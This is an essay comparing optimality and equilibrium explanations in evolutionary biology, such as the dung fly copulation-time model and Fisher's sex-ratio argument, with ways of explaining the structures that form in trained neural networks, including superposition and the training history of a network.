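# Optimality and equilibrium explanations in evolutionary biology as a model for explaining trained neural networks

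## Background: natural selection, network training and the question they share

Biologists often explain a trait by showing that it does better than the alternatives open to the organism. They pick a measure of success, work out how each alternative would score, and compare the best one with what the organism does. Some researchers who study artificial neural networks explain what they find inside a network in much the same way, starting from the quantity that training reduces. Neither group has to reconstruct the history of what it explains, which makes the method attractive but is also the main reason people distrust it.

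The yellow dung fly mates on and around fresh cattle dung, and copulation lasts about 36 minutes on average. A male that stays longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and leaves him less time to look for another female. Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020), in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*, report that a model of this trade-off predicts an optimal duration of 42 minutes.

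In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks so small that a single number in the middle had to carry information about two separate properties of the input. When each property appeared only rarely, the trained networks stored both in that number, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Such a network fails when both properties appear together, but its average error is lower than that of a network that keeps one property and drops the other.

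We can answer both why the fly stays for 36 minutes and why the network stores two things in one place by saying that the alternatives do worse. The two fields share the question of whether that answer counts as an explanation and, if so, what exactly it explains.

### Natural selection

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1970 summary of the process, perhaps the most cited. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While these conditions hold, the population will change. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes wolves whose long legs let them narrowly catch prey, so they leave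 more copies of the genes for long legs. One round of this shifts the population only slightly, so an explanation of an adaptation must add that the cycle repeats.

Biologists call success in this process fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring that an organism of a certain type can expect to leave in a certain environment. The definition uses expected offspring to keep fitness distinct from actual survival. Herbert Spencer wrote in 1864 that the fittest survive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its discussion of fitness with his phrase. If "fittest" meant only "those that did survive", the phrase would be true whatever happened.

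Biologists can rarely count an animal's lifetime offspring, so their models use a stand-in that is easier to measure, called the model's currency. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, recalls that in his early dung fly research he measured the value of a male's time in eggs fertilised per minute.

Populations also change by accident. Suppose a rockfall kills most of the short-legged wolves in a valley. The long-legged wolves leave more offspring and long legs become more common, but not because long legs helped them. Biologists call this drift, and it has most effect in small populations, where a few accidents can change the proportions considerably. The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that the statement "different variants sometimes reproduce at different rates" fits selection and drift equally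 well. To tell them apart, one needs to know whether the difference in the trait caused the difference in reproduction. It would also help to know whether the same set-up, run again, would give a similar result. If the wolves' long legs were due to drift, a proof that long legs are best would not explain why the wolves have them.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections between simple units, called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

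The tiny network described above is small enough to work through by hand. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, stand for two features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents; in a network that classifies photographs it might be a curve or a floppy ear. Here the features are just numbers between 0 and 1, and most of the time they are 0. The network computes one hidden number from them, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. To recover the inputs it multiplies h by w₁ and by w₂ and replaces negative results with zero. (The full version also adds an adjustable constant before that last step. The constant is zero in what follows.)

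Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The input (1, 0) gives h = 1, which multiplies out to (1, −1). The network sets the negative number to zero, so the output is (1, 0), which is correct. The input (0, 1) gives h = −1, then (−1, 1), then (0, 1), which is also correct. But the input (1, 1) gives h = 0 and an output of (0, 0), so both values are wrong. If instead w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the network always recovers x₁ and loses x₂ completely.

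Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They became interested in it because it would explain why researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated features, in larger networks.

Training sets a network's weights automatically. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a learning system into an architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), a set of data, an objective and a learning rule. The objective, usually called the loss, is a number measuring how badly the network does on the data. For the tiny network, it is the squared difference between each input and its reconstruction, weighted by the feature's importance and added up over the data. Engineers choose the loss and write it down before training begins, so it is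 known, whereas a biologist has to guess at a currency.

Training starts from random weights. The usual learning rule, gradient descent, finds for each weight how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up a little, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, one step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) is the list of all the weights after t steps, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes and η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent.

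Chance therefore enters training twice, through the starting weights and through the order of the data, and a single number, the seed, fixes both. A researcher who changes only the seed gets a second network with the same architecture, data and loss but a different history. Simon and colleagues stress that training is open to inspection, since researchers can record every weight, slope and loss value along the way. Researchers can also rerun training, at least for small networks, and see which results recur, which they cannot do with the evolution of wolves.

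### Local and global optima

"The best available" can mean a local optimum or the global optimum. A set of weights is a local optimum if every small change to it raises the loss, and the global optimum if no other set has a lower loss. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so it can stop at a local optimum even when much better weights exist. This is usually pictured as a landscape in which height represents loss and training moves downhill into a valley, which may not be the deepest one. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends in that valley.

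Selection has a similar limitation, except that it tends to increase fitness, whereas training reduces loss. If every small heritable change makes an organism less fit, selection tends to keep the population as it is, even when some large change would be an improvement.

Gradient descent can miss the best solution even in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions and found that gradient descent had trouble moving between solutions with different geometric shapes and often stopped at one that was not the best. To get clean results, they fitted each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. In the simpler case of two features in one dimension, they trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the worst before averaging.

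This was reasonable, since the aim was to map the optimal solutions. But for the five-feature networks, it means that the best of several training runs finds the optimum, while a single run often does not. An argument from what is best to what exists always needs the optimisation assumption, which is that the real process reaches the best option. People can doubt this assumption while accepting the whole calculation.

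### Three questions about a structure

We can ask what any structure does and how it does it, why it is there rather than some alternative, and by what steps it arose. People use the word "why" for all of these questions, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

Biologists have given two very different accounts of how a male dung fly's sperm displaces the sperm a female has already stored. Parker's early work treated the female as passive and assumed that the male's sperm entered her storage organs at a constant rate, pushing out the sperm already there. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa* (Simmons, 2026) describes the work that overturned this view. Simmons and others labelled males with different radioactive isotopes and found that the male delivers sperm to an outer chamber, the bursa, and the female's own ducts then move it into storage much more slowly. Models with an active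 female then predicted the observed copulation time much better than models with a passive one.

The 42-minute figure predates this discovery. The calculation behind it used a curve relating time spent copulating to eggs gained, which Parker had from experiments in which he interrupted matings. The calculation addresses a contrastive question (one of the form "why this rather than that?"), namely why copulation lasts about 40 minutes rather than 10 or 90. It did not require a correct account of how one male's sperm displaces another's, and it does not provide one. It also does not show how long the fly's ancestors copulated, or which mutations changed the duration and in what order.

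The same division works for the tiny network. We can work out from the arithmetic with w₁ and w₂ what the network does and how. A comparison of losses bears on why it stores both features rather than one. The record of training gives the steps, from the starting weights onwards. Weights of −1 and 1 produce exactly the same outputs as weights of 1 and −1, and so the same loss, which means that comparing losses cannot explain why a particular network ends up with one arrangement rather than the other. That depends on the network's seed, and the training steps account for it.

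Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, proposed in 1963 that a full understanding of a behaviour covers its function, its mechanism, its development in the individual and its evolution in the species. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published a version for machines in 2019, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* sets out. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates it for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It places training data and architecture under development, and uses "evolution" for the incentives that shaped which kinds of model people build. On this scheme, a network's training corresponds to the development of an individual animal rather than the evolution of its species. This matters because optimality arguments in biology rely on what selection does over many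 generations, and someone who applies them to networks is instead treating training as the counterpart of selection.

The dispute about networks is over which of the three questions a derivation from an optimum answers. Its defenders can say that it answers the contrastive question, and that this is a legitimate "why" question. A sceptic can reply that the derivation only lets us predict a structure, and that explaining the structure requires knowing how it works or how it came about.

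### Where the comparison comes from

The current argument goes back to Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in the online magazine The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at the finished network and ignore how it changed during training. She opens with the cuckoo. For centuries Europeans thought the bird that feeds a cuckoo chick was a gracious host, and recognising that it has been tricked takes some knowledge of how the cuckoo's habits evolved. She argues that structures in a network might mislead us in the same way if they are side effects of early training or leftovers from it, like the human tailbone. She grants that stochastic gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution".

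In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra adapted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent. She said most people in her field are trying to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, distinguish the computations a model performs from the reasons those computations developed. They criticize most research on the insides of networks for only describing the computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of that research, also reports that most of it still treats a trained model as static.

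Saphra uses "why" to ask for a historical explanation. A biologist who works out the best length of copulation for a dung fly also answers a "why" question, but without using history. Biologists have long used both kinds of explanation, and they have argued at length about when the kind without history can be trusted. An appeal to evolutionary biology is therefore not enough to show that interpretability researchers should study training.

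## Optimality models in biology

The dung fly argument combines a calculation of the best copulation time with the assumption that selection led the flies to copulate for that long. Biologists need different kinds of evidence for each.

### The parts of the calculation

*Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice 2013) names the parts of an optimality model. The strategy set is the set of options the model compares, which for the dung fly are all the lengths of time a male might copulate. The currency is the quantity used to rank the options, here eggs fertilised per minute, and the optimisation criterion is whether to maximise or minimise it. The objective function is the formula for calculating how much of the currency each option yields.

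Constraints and trade-offs determine the shape of that formula. A constraint is a limit the organism cannot avoid, such as how long it takes to find another female. A trade-off means that more of one useful thing brings less of another. If longer copulation did not reduce the male's time for finding other females, his best strategy would be never to leave.

Whether something is a constraint or an option depends on what the modeller wants to know. After copulating, a male dung fly stays on the female for about 16 minutes while she lays her eggs, and fends off other males. The model of copulation time treats this guarding as fixed. Simmons and colleagues also describe a calculation in which the male chooses whether to guard. A male that leaves at once saves the 16 minutes, but another male will probably catch the unguarded female and mate with her. On a crowded dropping, the lost eggs outweigh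 the saved time.

A modeller can easily include impossible options in the strategy set. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, borrows an example from the biologist John Maynard Smith in which longer leg bones make an animal faster but also break more easily. A modeller who forgot this would list four kinds of leg (long or short, strong or weak) and predict that zebras have long, strong ones. If longer bones are always weaker, there are only two kinds to compare, long and weak or short and strong. Sober argues that constraints like this only determine which options were available, and so are not the objection to the whole approach that people sometimes take them to be. I think most modellers would agree that their job includes identifying those options. A claim that a trait is the best available is therefore only as reliable as the modeller's list of options. The same applies to neural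 networks, where the loss is known but someone still has to decide which alternative structures to compare.

### Parker's dung flies

Female dung flies mate with several males, and most arrive at the dung already carrying sperm. To work out what a male gains by mating with such a female, Parker needed to know whose sperm fertilised her eggs. Parker recalls that he had no genetic markers, so he irradiated some males with cobalt-60. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but the eggs did not hatch. When a female mated with two males, the second fertilised about 80% of her eggs.

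This explains much of what males do. A male can still gain by mating with a female who has already mated, but if he leaves before she lays her eggs, he is likely to lose most of what he gained.

The calculation needs two more facts. One is the curve of diminishing returns that Parker got from interrupting matings. Call it E(c), the number of eggs a male fertilises by copulating for c minutes. The other, from his field observations, is that searching for a female and guarding her take 156 minutes on average. One full cycle of searching, copulating and guarding therefore lasts 156 + c minutes, and the male's rate of gain is

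R(c) = E(c)/(156 + c)

To find the best c, we look for the point where the slope of R is zero. Writing E′(c) for the slope of the egg curve, the slope of R is

R′(c) = [E′(c)(156 + c) − E(c)]/(156 + c)²

The bottom of this fraction is always positive, so the slope is zero when the top is zero, which gives

E′(c) = E(c)/(156 + c)

The left side is the number of eggs the male would gain from one more minute with this female. The right side is his average gain per minute over the whole cycle. Staying raises his average until the gain from the next minute falls below it, and then he should leave. Because the returns diminish throughout, this happens only once. Eric Charnov published the general version in 1976, for animals deciding when to leave a patch of food, and biologists call it the marginal value theorem.

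A graph gives the same answer. Time runs along the horizontal axis from zero, and the vertical axis shows eggs. The curve stays at zero for the first 156 minutes, then rises steeply at first and more gently later. A straight line from the origin to any point on the curve has a slope equal to eggs divided by total time, which is the rate the male should maximise. The steepest line that still reaches the curve just touches it at one point, and that point is the optimum.

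Rice gives the result as 41 minutes, a minute less than the figure in Simmons and colleagues. The observed average is about 36.

### What the model says would change

A formula in place of Parker's measured curve lets us see how the optimum responds when circumstances change. The numbers from here to the end of the table are an illustration and not data about flies. Let

E(c) = 1 − exp(−kc)

where 1 stands for the most eggs a male could get from one mating and k sets how quickly he approaches that ceiling. Counting real eggs instead would multiply both sides of the condition by the same number and leave the optimum where it is. With this curve the condition becomes

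exp(kc) = 1 + k(156 + c)

For k = 0.0635 per minute, both sides are about 13.5 when c is 41. I chose that k to make the answer 41, so the match is not evidence for the model. The model is useful for predicting how the optimum changes. If females become scarcer, and searching plus guarding takes 200 minutes instead of 156, the optimum rises to about 44 minutes. Males should therefore stay longer when the next female is harder to find, but only by about three minutes, even though the time between copulations has increased by more than a quarter.

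We can also ask how much a male loses by getting it wrong.

| Copulation time (minutes) | Share of the possible eggs from one mating | Eggs per minute, as a share of the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 60% |
| 20 | 72% | 87% |
| 36 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 41 | 93% | 100% |
| 60 | 98% | 96% |
| 90 | 99.7% | 86% |

A male that leaves after 10 minutes does very badly, while one that leaves after 36 loses about half of one per cent. If the real curve is anything like this one, the model explains well why copulation lasts about 40 minutes rather than 10, but explains almost nothing about why it lasts 36 rather than 41.

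### From the best option to the actual one

Everything so far would also be true of a population that reached its copulation time by accident. Rice therefore insists that the modeller also give a reason to expect that the strategy we observe will be the best one. The optimisation assumption provides that reason.

For the dung fly, it includes the claims that males who fertilise eggs faster have higher fitness and that nothing else interfered with selection. Parker's model rules out such interference by idealising. It treats the population as infinite, which removes drift. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, adds that the model assumes the flies mate at random and pass on their copulation times perfectly, as if each had a single parent. Modellers know that these assumptions are false of real flies, but they are betting that a more realistic model would give nearly the same result. If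 they are right, the optimum is also the population's equilibrium, the point at which it settles.

Selection can fail to make the fittest trait universal because of how the trait is inherited. Sober imagines zebras that run at three speeds, where the fastest are also the fittest. Each zebra carries two copies of the relevant gene. Fast zebras have one copy of version A and one of version a, medium ones have two of A, and slow ones have two of a. Even if every zebra in one generation were fast, only about half of their foals would inherit one copy of each version, and the rest would be medium or slow. The herd therefore never becomes uniformly fast, even though selection favours speed in every generation. A biologist may also observe a population before selection has finished.

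Biologists would call both the zebras' genetics and the brittleness of long bones constraints, which causes some confusion. Brittleness limits which legs are possible, so it belongs in the calculation of the optimum. The genetics stops a herd from settling on a speed that is possible, which is a reason to doubt the optimisation assumption.

The assumption also allows selection to make a population worse off. An optimality model needs the fittest of the available types to take over, whatever happens to average fitness. In another of Sober's examples, fast zebras kick up more dust, and lions find herds by looking for dust. A fast zebra still escapes more often than a slow one in the same herd, so speed spreads, and as it does, every zebra's chances of survival fall.

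### The gap between 41 and 36

I think a prediction that is off by five minutes is reasonably impressive. Parker took the egg curve from experiments and the 156 minutes from the field, and neither is a measurement of how long flies choose to copulate, so the prediction could have come out at 10 minutes or at two hours. And if the peak is as flat as it appears from the table, a five-minute error reduces a male's reproductive success so little that selection would have had trouble removing it.

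That last point is a reason not to worry about the gap, but it doesn't explain it. The measurements may be slightly off, copulation may have some disadvantage that the model leaves out, or the flies may not be at the optimum. We cannot tell which from the average copulation time.

We could easily adjust the model to close the gap. In the illustrative version, the optimum falls to 36 minutes if males approach the ceiling about a fifth faster (k of about 0.076), or if searching and guarding take about 103 minutes instead of 156. We could also keep those numbers and add a penalty for each minute of copulation, on the grounds that it tires the male or attracts rivals, then choose the penalty that makes the optimum 36 minutes. But we could have done the same if the flies had copulated for 25 minutes. Adding constraints until the model fits doesn't test whether the behaviour is optimal, because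 no behaviour would have counted against it.

Researchers who add a constraint to fix a wrong prediction can test it by measuring the constraint separately and then predicting a different quantity. Much of the later dung fly research, reviewed by Simmons and colleagues, did this. Small males transfer sperm more slowly than large ones. They also take longer to find and guard a female, because they lose more fights. Both differences increase the optimal copulation time, so small males should copulate for longer, and they do. The model, which treated the female as passive, fitted well except for the very smallest males, whose predicted times were much too long. After the modellers added indirect sperm transfer, which researchers had discovered in separate experiments, a simulation came close to the observed times for males of every natural size.

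Females also vary in size. Larger females carry more eggs, which makes it worthwhile for a male to stay longer, and they have larger sperm stores, which take longer to fill with new sperm. With both effects included, the model correctly predicted how long copulation lasts and how steeply that time rises with female size. For females that a male had taken from a rival partway through laying, it predicted a slightly steeper rise with the number of eggs left than the flies showed. I find these results far more persuasive than the original 41 against 36, because a model is much less likely to match a whole pattern across males and females of different sizes by luck than to land near a single average.

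The work on matings away from the dung is less convincing. In experiments without dung, copulation lasted about 10% longer. Simmons and colleagues explain that the theory predicts shorter matings there if males are as likely to meet virgin females in either place, because the female will probably mate again before laying. If searching away from the dung is a separate tactic that some males adopt, the theory probably predicts longer matings, because a male may take longer to find the next female. They favour the second account and may well be right, but without measured search times, the theory could have accommodated either result.

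The choice of currency gives the modeller similar freedom. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* (1994) assumes that males maximise their reproductive success per day, and it lets the best decision depend on a male's sperm reserves, how often he meets females and the time of day. It predicts that larger males should copulate for longer, but around the dung smaller males do. The comparison is imperfect because diet and sperm reserves also enter the 1994 model. In both this model and Parker's, the fly does what is best, but the models differ on what is best, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

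Rice argues more generally that accurate prediction does not make a model a good explanation. False assumptions can still imply the right answer. The mistaken assumption that the female is passive had little effect on the accuracy of the predicted average, and the error showed only in the smallest males. So we need separate evidence for the parts of the model that are meant to explain the behavior, which here are the diminishing returns, the time between copulations and the link between eggs and fitness.

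### What the models are for

Biologists usually assume optimisation while they work, and use these models to test whether they have understood the options, the currency and the constraints, rather than to prove that natural selection produces optimal organisms. When a prediction fails, they conclude that they have misunderstood the animal and look for what they missed. This approach worked well in the case of the very small males.

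This is a sensible way to do research, but it limits what a success can show. If a biologist responds to every failure by revising the constraints, the optimisation assumption is never tested, and the eventual fit is not evidence for it. To test the assumption, a biologist has to fix the rest of the model in advance and be prepared to find that the organism falls short of the optimum.

Sober argues, against critics who would do without optimality models altogether, that to find out whether an organism is imperfectly adapted, we have to know what perfect adaptation would look like. Even someone who expects the organism to fall short of the optimum therefore needs to calculate it. For example, researchers could say that dung flies stop copulating five minutes early only because they had worked out the optimal time to stop.

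## Equilibrium explanations and whether they are causal

We have the strongest reason to expect a population to reach a predicted state when it would get there from almost any starting point. We could then explain the state without knowing where the population started, so its history seems irrelevant to the explanation. Philosophers call this an equilibrium explanation. Their standard example is the ratio of males to females, which is close to even in many species. Since the early 1980s, they have argued about whether such explanations are causal.

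### Why sex ratios even out

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published the argument in 1930. It follows parents, their children and their grandchildren. Suppose the children's generation has 20 males and 80 females, who together have 160 offspring. Each of these offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 8 offspring each and the females average 2.

A mother with ten sons can expect 80 grandchildren, and a mother with ten daughters can expect 20. A mother with the same mix as the rest of the population, two sons and eight daughters, can expect 32. If parents pass on a tendency to have more sons or more daughters, the tendency to have sons will spread and males will become more common.

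The advantage shrinks as this happens. Each row of the table describes 100 adults, and I assume every female has two offspring however many males there are.

| Males | Females | Offspring | Average per male | Average per female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 160 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | 60 | 120 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 2 |

In a population of 100 with 40 males, a son brings in one more grandchild than a daughter on average. With 50 males, sons and daughters bring in equal numbers, and with 60, parents do better by having daughters. Selection therefore moves the sex ratio towards even from both sides. Once the ratio is even, a mother of ten can expect 20 grandchildren whatever mix of sons and daughters she has, so selection does not favour families with equal numbers of each. The ratio would also be even if half the mothers had only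 sons and the other half had only daughters. Fisher's argument therefore explains the sex ratio of the population but not the make-up of each family.

Darwin tried a version of this argument in 1871 and withdrew it three years later. Sober points out in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* that Darwin's version relied on monogamy, because it treated the surplus males or females as having no mate. Carl Düsing, who worked out the algebra in 1884, saw that only the averages matter. If one of the 20 males fathers all 160 offspring and the other 19 father none, a mother can still expect eight grandchildren from a son.

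The argument does need other conditions, and *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* lists random mating and heritable differences between parents in the sex ratio of their offspring. If every parent had the same inherited tendency to produce four daughters for each son, the ratio of males to females would stay at 20 to 80, because selection would have no differences to act on.

### Costs and mating arrangements

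Fisher's own conclusion was about how much parents spend on each sex, and this changes the answer when sons and daughters differ in cost. Let C1 be the average cost of raising a son and C2 the average cost of raising a daughter, in food, time or anything else a parent can run out of. Each mother has a total of T to spend and spends a share p of it on sons. She raises pT/C1 sons and (1 − p)T/C2 daughters. If the children's generation has m males, f females and N offspring, each son brings her N/m grandchildren and each daughter N/f. Her total is

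G(p) = (N/m)(pT/C1) + (N/f)((1 − p)T/C2)

Suppose one mother spends a different share, p*, on sons. Compared with the other mothers, she gains

G(p*) − G(p) = NT(p* − p)[1/(mC1) − 1/(fC2)]

Here mC1 is the total the population has invested in sons, and fC2 is the total it has invested in daughters. If it has invested less in sons, the bracket is positive, and she gains by investing more in sons than the others do. If it has invested less in daughters, she gains by investing more in daughters. When mC1 = fC2, she neither gains nor loses by differing from the others.

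Write r for the share of males, m/(m + f). Equal spending then gives the general formula that Rice takes from Charnov's 1982 book on sex allocation:

r = C2/(C1 + C2)

If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, r is one half, but if a son takes twice as much as a daughter, r is one third. We can check the second case with 40 males and 80 females that have 160 offspring, so that a son produces four grandchildren on average and a daughter two. A mother with 12 units of resources can raise six sons at two units each or twelve daughters at one unit each, and she has 24 grandchildren either way.

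The formula also applies to human births. More boys than girls die while their parents are still supporting them, so parents invest less in the average son than in the average daughter. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* concludes that equal investment in the two sexes should produce more boys than girls at birth, as it does.

Fisher also assumed that mating is random across a large population. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what happens without that assumption. He considered parasitic wasps whose young mate with each other in the host where they hatch, before the females fly off to find new hosts. If only one mother has laid eggs in a host, her sons can mate only with her daughters and compete only with each other. She therefore does best by producing just enough sons to fertilise all her daughters.

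For n mothers who lay equal numbers of eggs in one host, we can again ask when no mother gains by being different. Let the other mothers each have a share r of sons, and let one mother have a share x. She gets grandchildren through her daughters, and through her sons she gets her share of all the matings in the host. Her total is proportional to

W(x) = (1 − x) + [x/(x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

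The slope of W is zero at x = r when

r = (n − 1)/(2n)

When two mothers lay eggs in the same host, the formula predicts that one quarter of the offspring will be male. With ten mothers it predicts 45%, and with a hundred, nearly half. For a single mother it predicts zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. The calculation ignores the wasps' unusual genetic inheritance, which makes the bias toward daughters slightly stronger. Because the predicted ratio approaches even as more mothers share a host, Fisher's result is a special case of Hamilton's, and changing who mates with whom changes the sex ratio that selection produces.

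### An equilibrium need not be a maximum

In the table, the group with 20 males has 160 offspring and the group with 50 has 100. Selection moves the population from the first ratio to the second, cutting its output by more than a third. Selection stops at the even ratio, although many other ratios would produce more young. More generally, Rice points out that when the value of an option depends on what the rest of the population does, the stable state may not maximise the model's currency. In Parker's model of the dung fly, the stable state does maximise it, because the best copulation time does not depend on how long other males copulate.

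In 1966 the biologist George Williams used this difference to test whether group selection had shaped sex ratios. Selection between groups should favour a surplus of females when a group has room to grow, while selection between individuals should favour Fisher's ratio. Williams reported that well-studied species have even ratios and concluded that group selection had not shaped them. Sober notes that Williams had the facts wrong, since many insects have far more females than males.

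Sober shows how such a surplus can spread with an example in which two mothers share each host and lay ten eggs each. An Even mother has five sons and five daughters, and a Biased mother has one son and nine daughters. Two Even mothers have 100 grandchildren between them, one of each type has 140, and two Biased mothers have 180. We can find each mother's own total by counting grandchildren through her sons as well as her daughters:

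| | Neighbour is Even | Neighbour is Biased |
|---|---|---|
| Even mother's total | 100 | 167 |
| Biased mother's total | 113 | 180 |

In a mixed host the Even mother beats her neighbour by 167 to 113, because five of the six males are her sons. But a mother does better by being Biased whichever type her neighbour is, so the Biased type spreads. Selection raises output here but doesn't maximise it, because with two mothers to a host the stable share of males is one quarter, which is more than are needed to mate with the daughters.

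Whether an equilibrium is stable is a separate question from whether it maximises anything. A population is at an equilibrium when selection is not changing it, and the equilibrium is stable when selection reverses small departures from it. The even sex ratio is stable because the rarer sex always has the advantage. An equilibrium is unstable if a type gains an advantage by becoming more common. Suppose type A animals average 3p offspring when A makes up a share p of the population, and type B animals average 2(1 − p). The types do equally well when p is 0.4. But if chance raises p slightly above 0.4, A will keep spreading until B has gone, and if chance lowers p slightly below 0.4, A will disappear.

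A state can also be stable but hard to reach. An all-B population is stable, although its members average two offspring and the members of an all-A population would average three. Selection leads to all B only if A starts below 40%, so to explain why a population is all B, we would have to add that it started in that range. Explaining an even sex ratio requires much less information about the starting point, because selection leads to it from any population with some males and some females.

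Sober calls an equilibrium global if a system reaches it from any starting point, and local if the system reaches it only from some starting points. Pendergraft explains in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* that the distinction is a matter of degree. The smaller the basin of attraction, the more we have to know about where the system started.

### Sober's argument and its critics

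In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) used Fisher's argument to show that some good explanations are not causal. On his account, a causal explanation describes an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present state. Fisher's argument does neither. It shows that the sex ratio would have become even whether males or females were in surplus a thousand years ago. Sober denies that joining all the possible histories with "or" would identify the cause, since only one of them happened.

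The philosopher Michael Strevens rejects this last step. Suppose someone releases a ball at the lip of a basin and it comes to rest at the bottom. We can explain why it stops there without saying where on the lip it started. Strevens argues that we have still described the ball's actual path, though very abstractly, because we have placed it in a large class of paths that all end at the bottom. In the same way, Fisher's argument places the population's actual history in a class of histories that all lead to an even ratio.

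Strevens also thinks that an explanation is shallow if it leaves a mechanism as a black box, known only by what it produces, and that filling in the mechanism makes the explanation deeper. Rice objects that if an equilibrium explanation works by giving a little information about the actual history, then more of that information should improve it, and often it does not. I don't think this objection works against Strevens when the information is about starting points, because he also holds that an explanation should leave out whatever made no difference. The ball's exact starting point made no difference to where it stopped, while the shape of the basin, gravity and friction all did.

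Pendergraft draws this distinction more clearly. Equilibrium explanations can vary separately in how much they include about the starting conditions and about the forces at work. Leaving out the starting conditions is often harmless. If we also left out the forces, we would be saying only that the population somehow reaches an even ratio, which hardly explains anything. Fisher's argument does include a force, because it shows that parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren. Pendergraft therefore requires only that an explanation give information about the causal factors that influenced whether the event happened, and Fisher's argument does. This seems to me the best reply to Sober, because Pendergraft can accept that Fisher's argument doesn't trace any actual history without giving up the claim that it is a causal explanation.

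Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, defends the stricter view that, with one exception that does not matter here, the reasons why an event happened are its causes. The defence depends on separating a reason why something happened from a reason why that reason is a reason. If Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches the rock, the window is intact because Joan put out her mitt. Joan's action is a reason only because Jill threw the rock, but nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw a rock at it.

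Skow applies this to the sex ratio. In his view, the cause of today's even ratio is that the population was never all male or all female. Strictly speaking, Fisher's argument answers the follow-up question of why that fact is enough to produce an even ratio. Skow still thinks it was an excellent response to the original question, because nobody would believe the answer without it.

This rescues the theory, but the cause it supplies seems to explain too little. Two species might both have sex ratios that were never extreme. In one, sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, and half the population is male. In the other, sons take twice the resources that daughters do, and a third of the population is male. Skow's cause is present in both, so it cannot explain why a species has half males rather than a third, but the relative resources needed to raise sons and daughters can. Skow could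 count these resource requirements as a further cause, just as the oxygen in a room is both a cause of a match lighting and the reason why striking the match lights it. But then part of what Fisher contributed belongs in the answer after all.

Rice thinks Sober was right that these explanations are not causal and adds that the models are too unrealistic to represent causes. Rice lists six idealisations. Two of them, perfect inheritance and an infinite population, are familiar from Parker's model. The other four are:

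- The curves and pay-offs are smoother or more constant than the real causes.
- The strategy set includes options that may never have competed in the population.
- Selection maximises the model's currency, although other things also affect survival.
- Selection pressures never change.

Models of the sex ratio usually assume that the organisms reproduce asexually. Rice concludes that such models give little or no accurate information about actual causes, and that they often explain better as a result. They apply to populations with very different genetics and histories and show which details did not matter.

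I find the list convincing as a description of the models, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A model can represent a cause inaccurately and still represent it. Assuming perfect inheritance exaggerates a real resemblance between parents and offspring. An infinite population has no drift, so the model cannot explain why the sex ratio fluctuates in a real population, but the rarer sex has an advantage in both. Rice replies that some idealisations are essential because the result does not follow without them. Without them we lose the exact ratio, but we would still expect a ratio close to even in a large but finite population, and nobody observes anything more exact than that.

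Every explanation leaves out most causes, and Potochnik argues in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* that which ones belong depends on what we are trying to find out. For example, Harris sparrows in a single flock range from pale to dark. Dark birds push pale ones away from food but risk injury from other dark birds. Since an injury harms a bird more than the food helps it, selection maintains a mixture. A biologist who studies how surroundings affect development might instead look for genes that make a bird darker or paler depending on the rest of the flock. Potochnik regards both explanations as legitimate and points out that neither biologist would learn what they wanted from the other's explanation.

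Potochnik does not allow researchers to leave out whatever they like. An adequate explanation has to satisfy

Pr(E | Cexpl) ≈ Pr(E | C)

where E is the event, Cexpl is the causal information in the explanation and C is the event's full causal history. In words, the causes we mention should make the event about as probable as all its causes together do. Fisher's argument passes this test if its conditions hold. Given equal costs, random mating and plenty of time, an even ratio is very likely, and learning what the ratio was in the year 1000 would barely change that.

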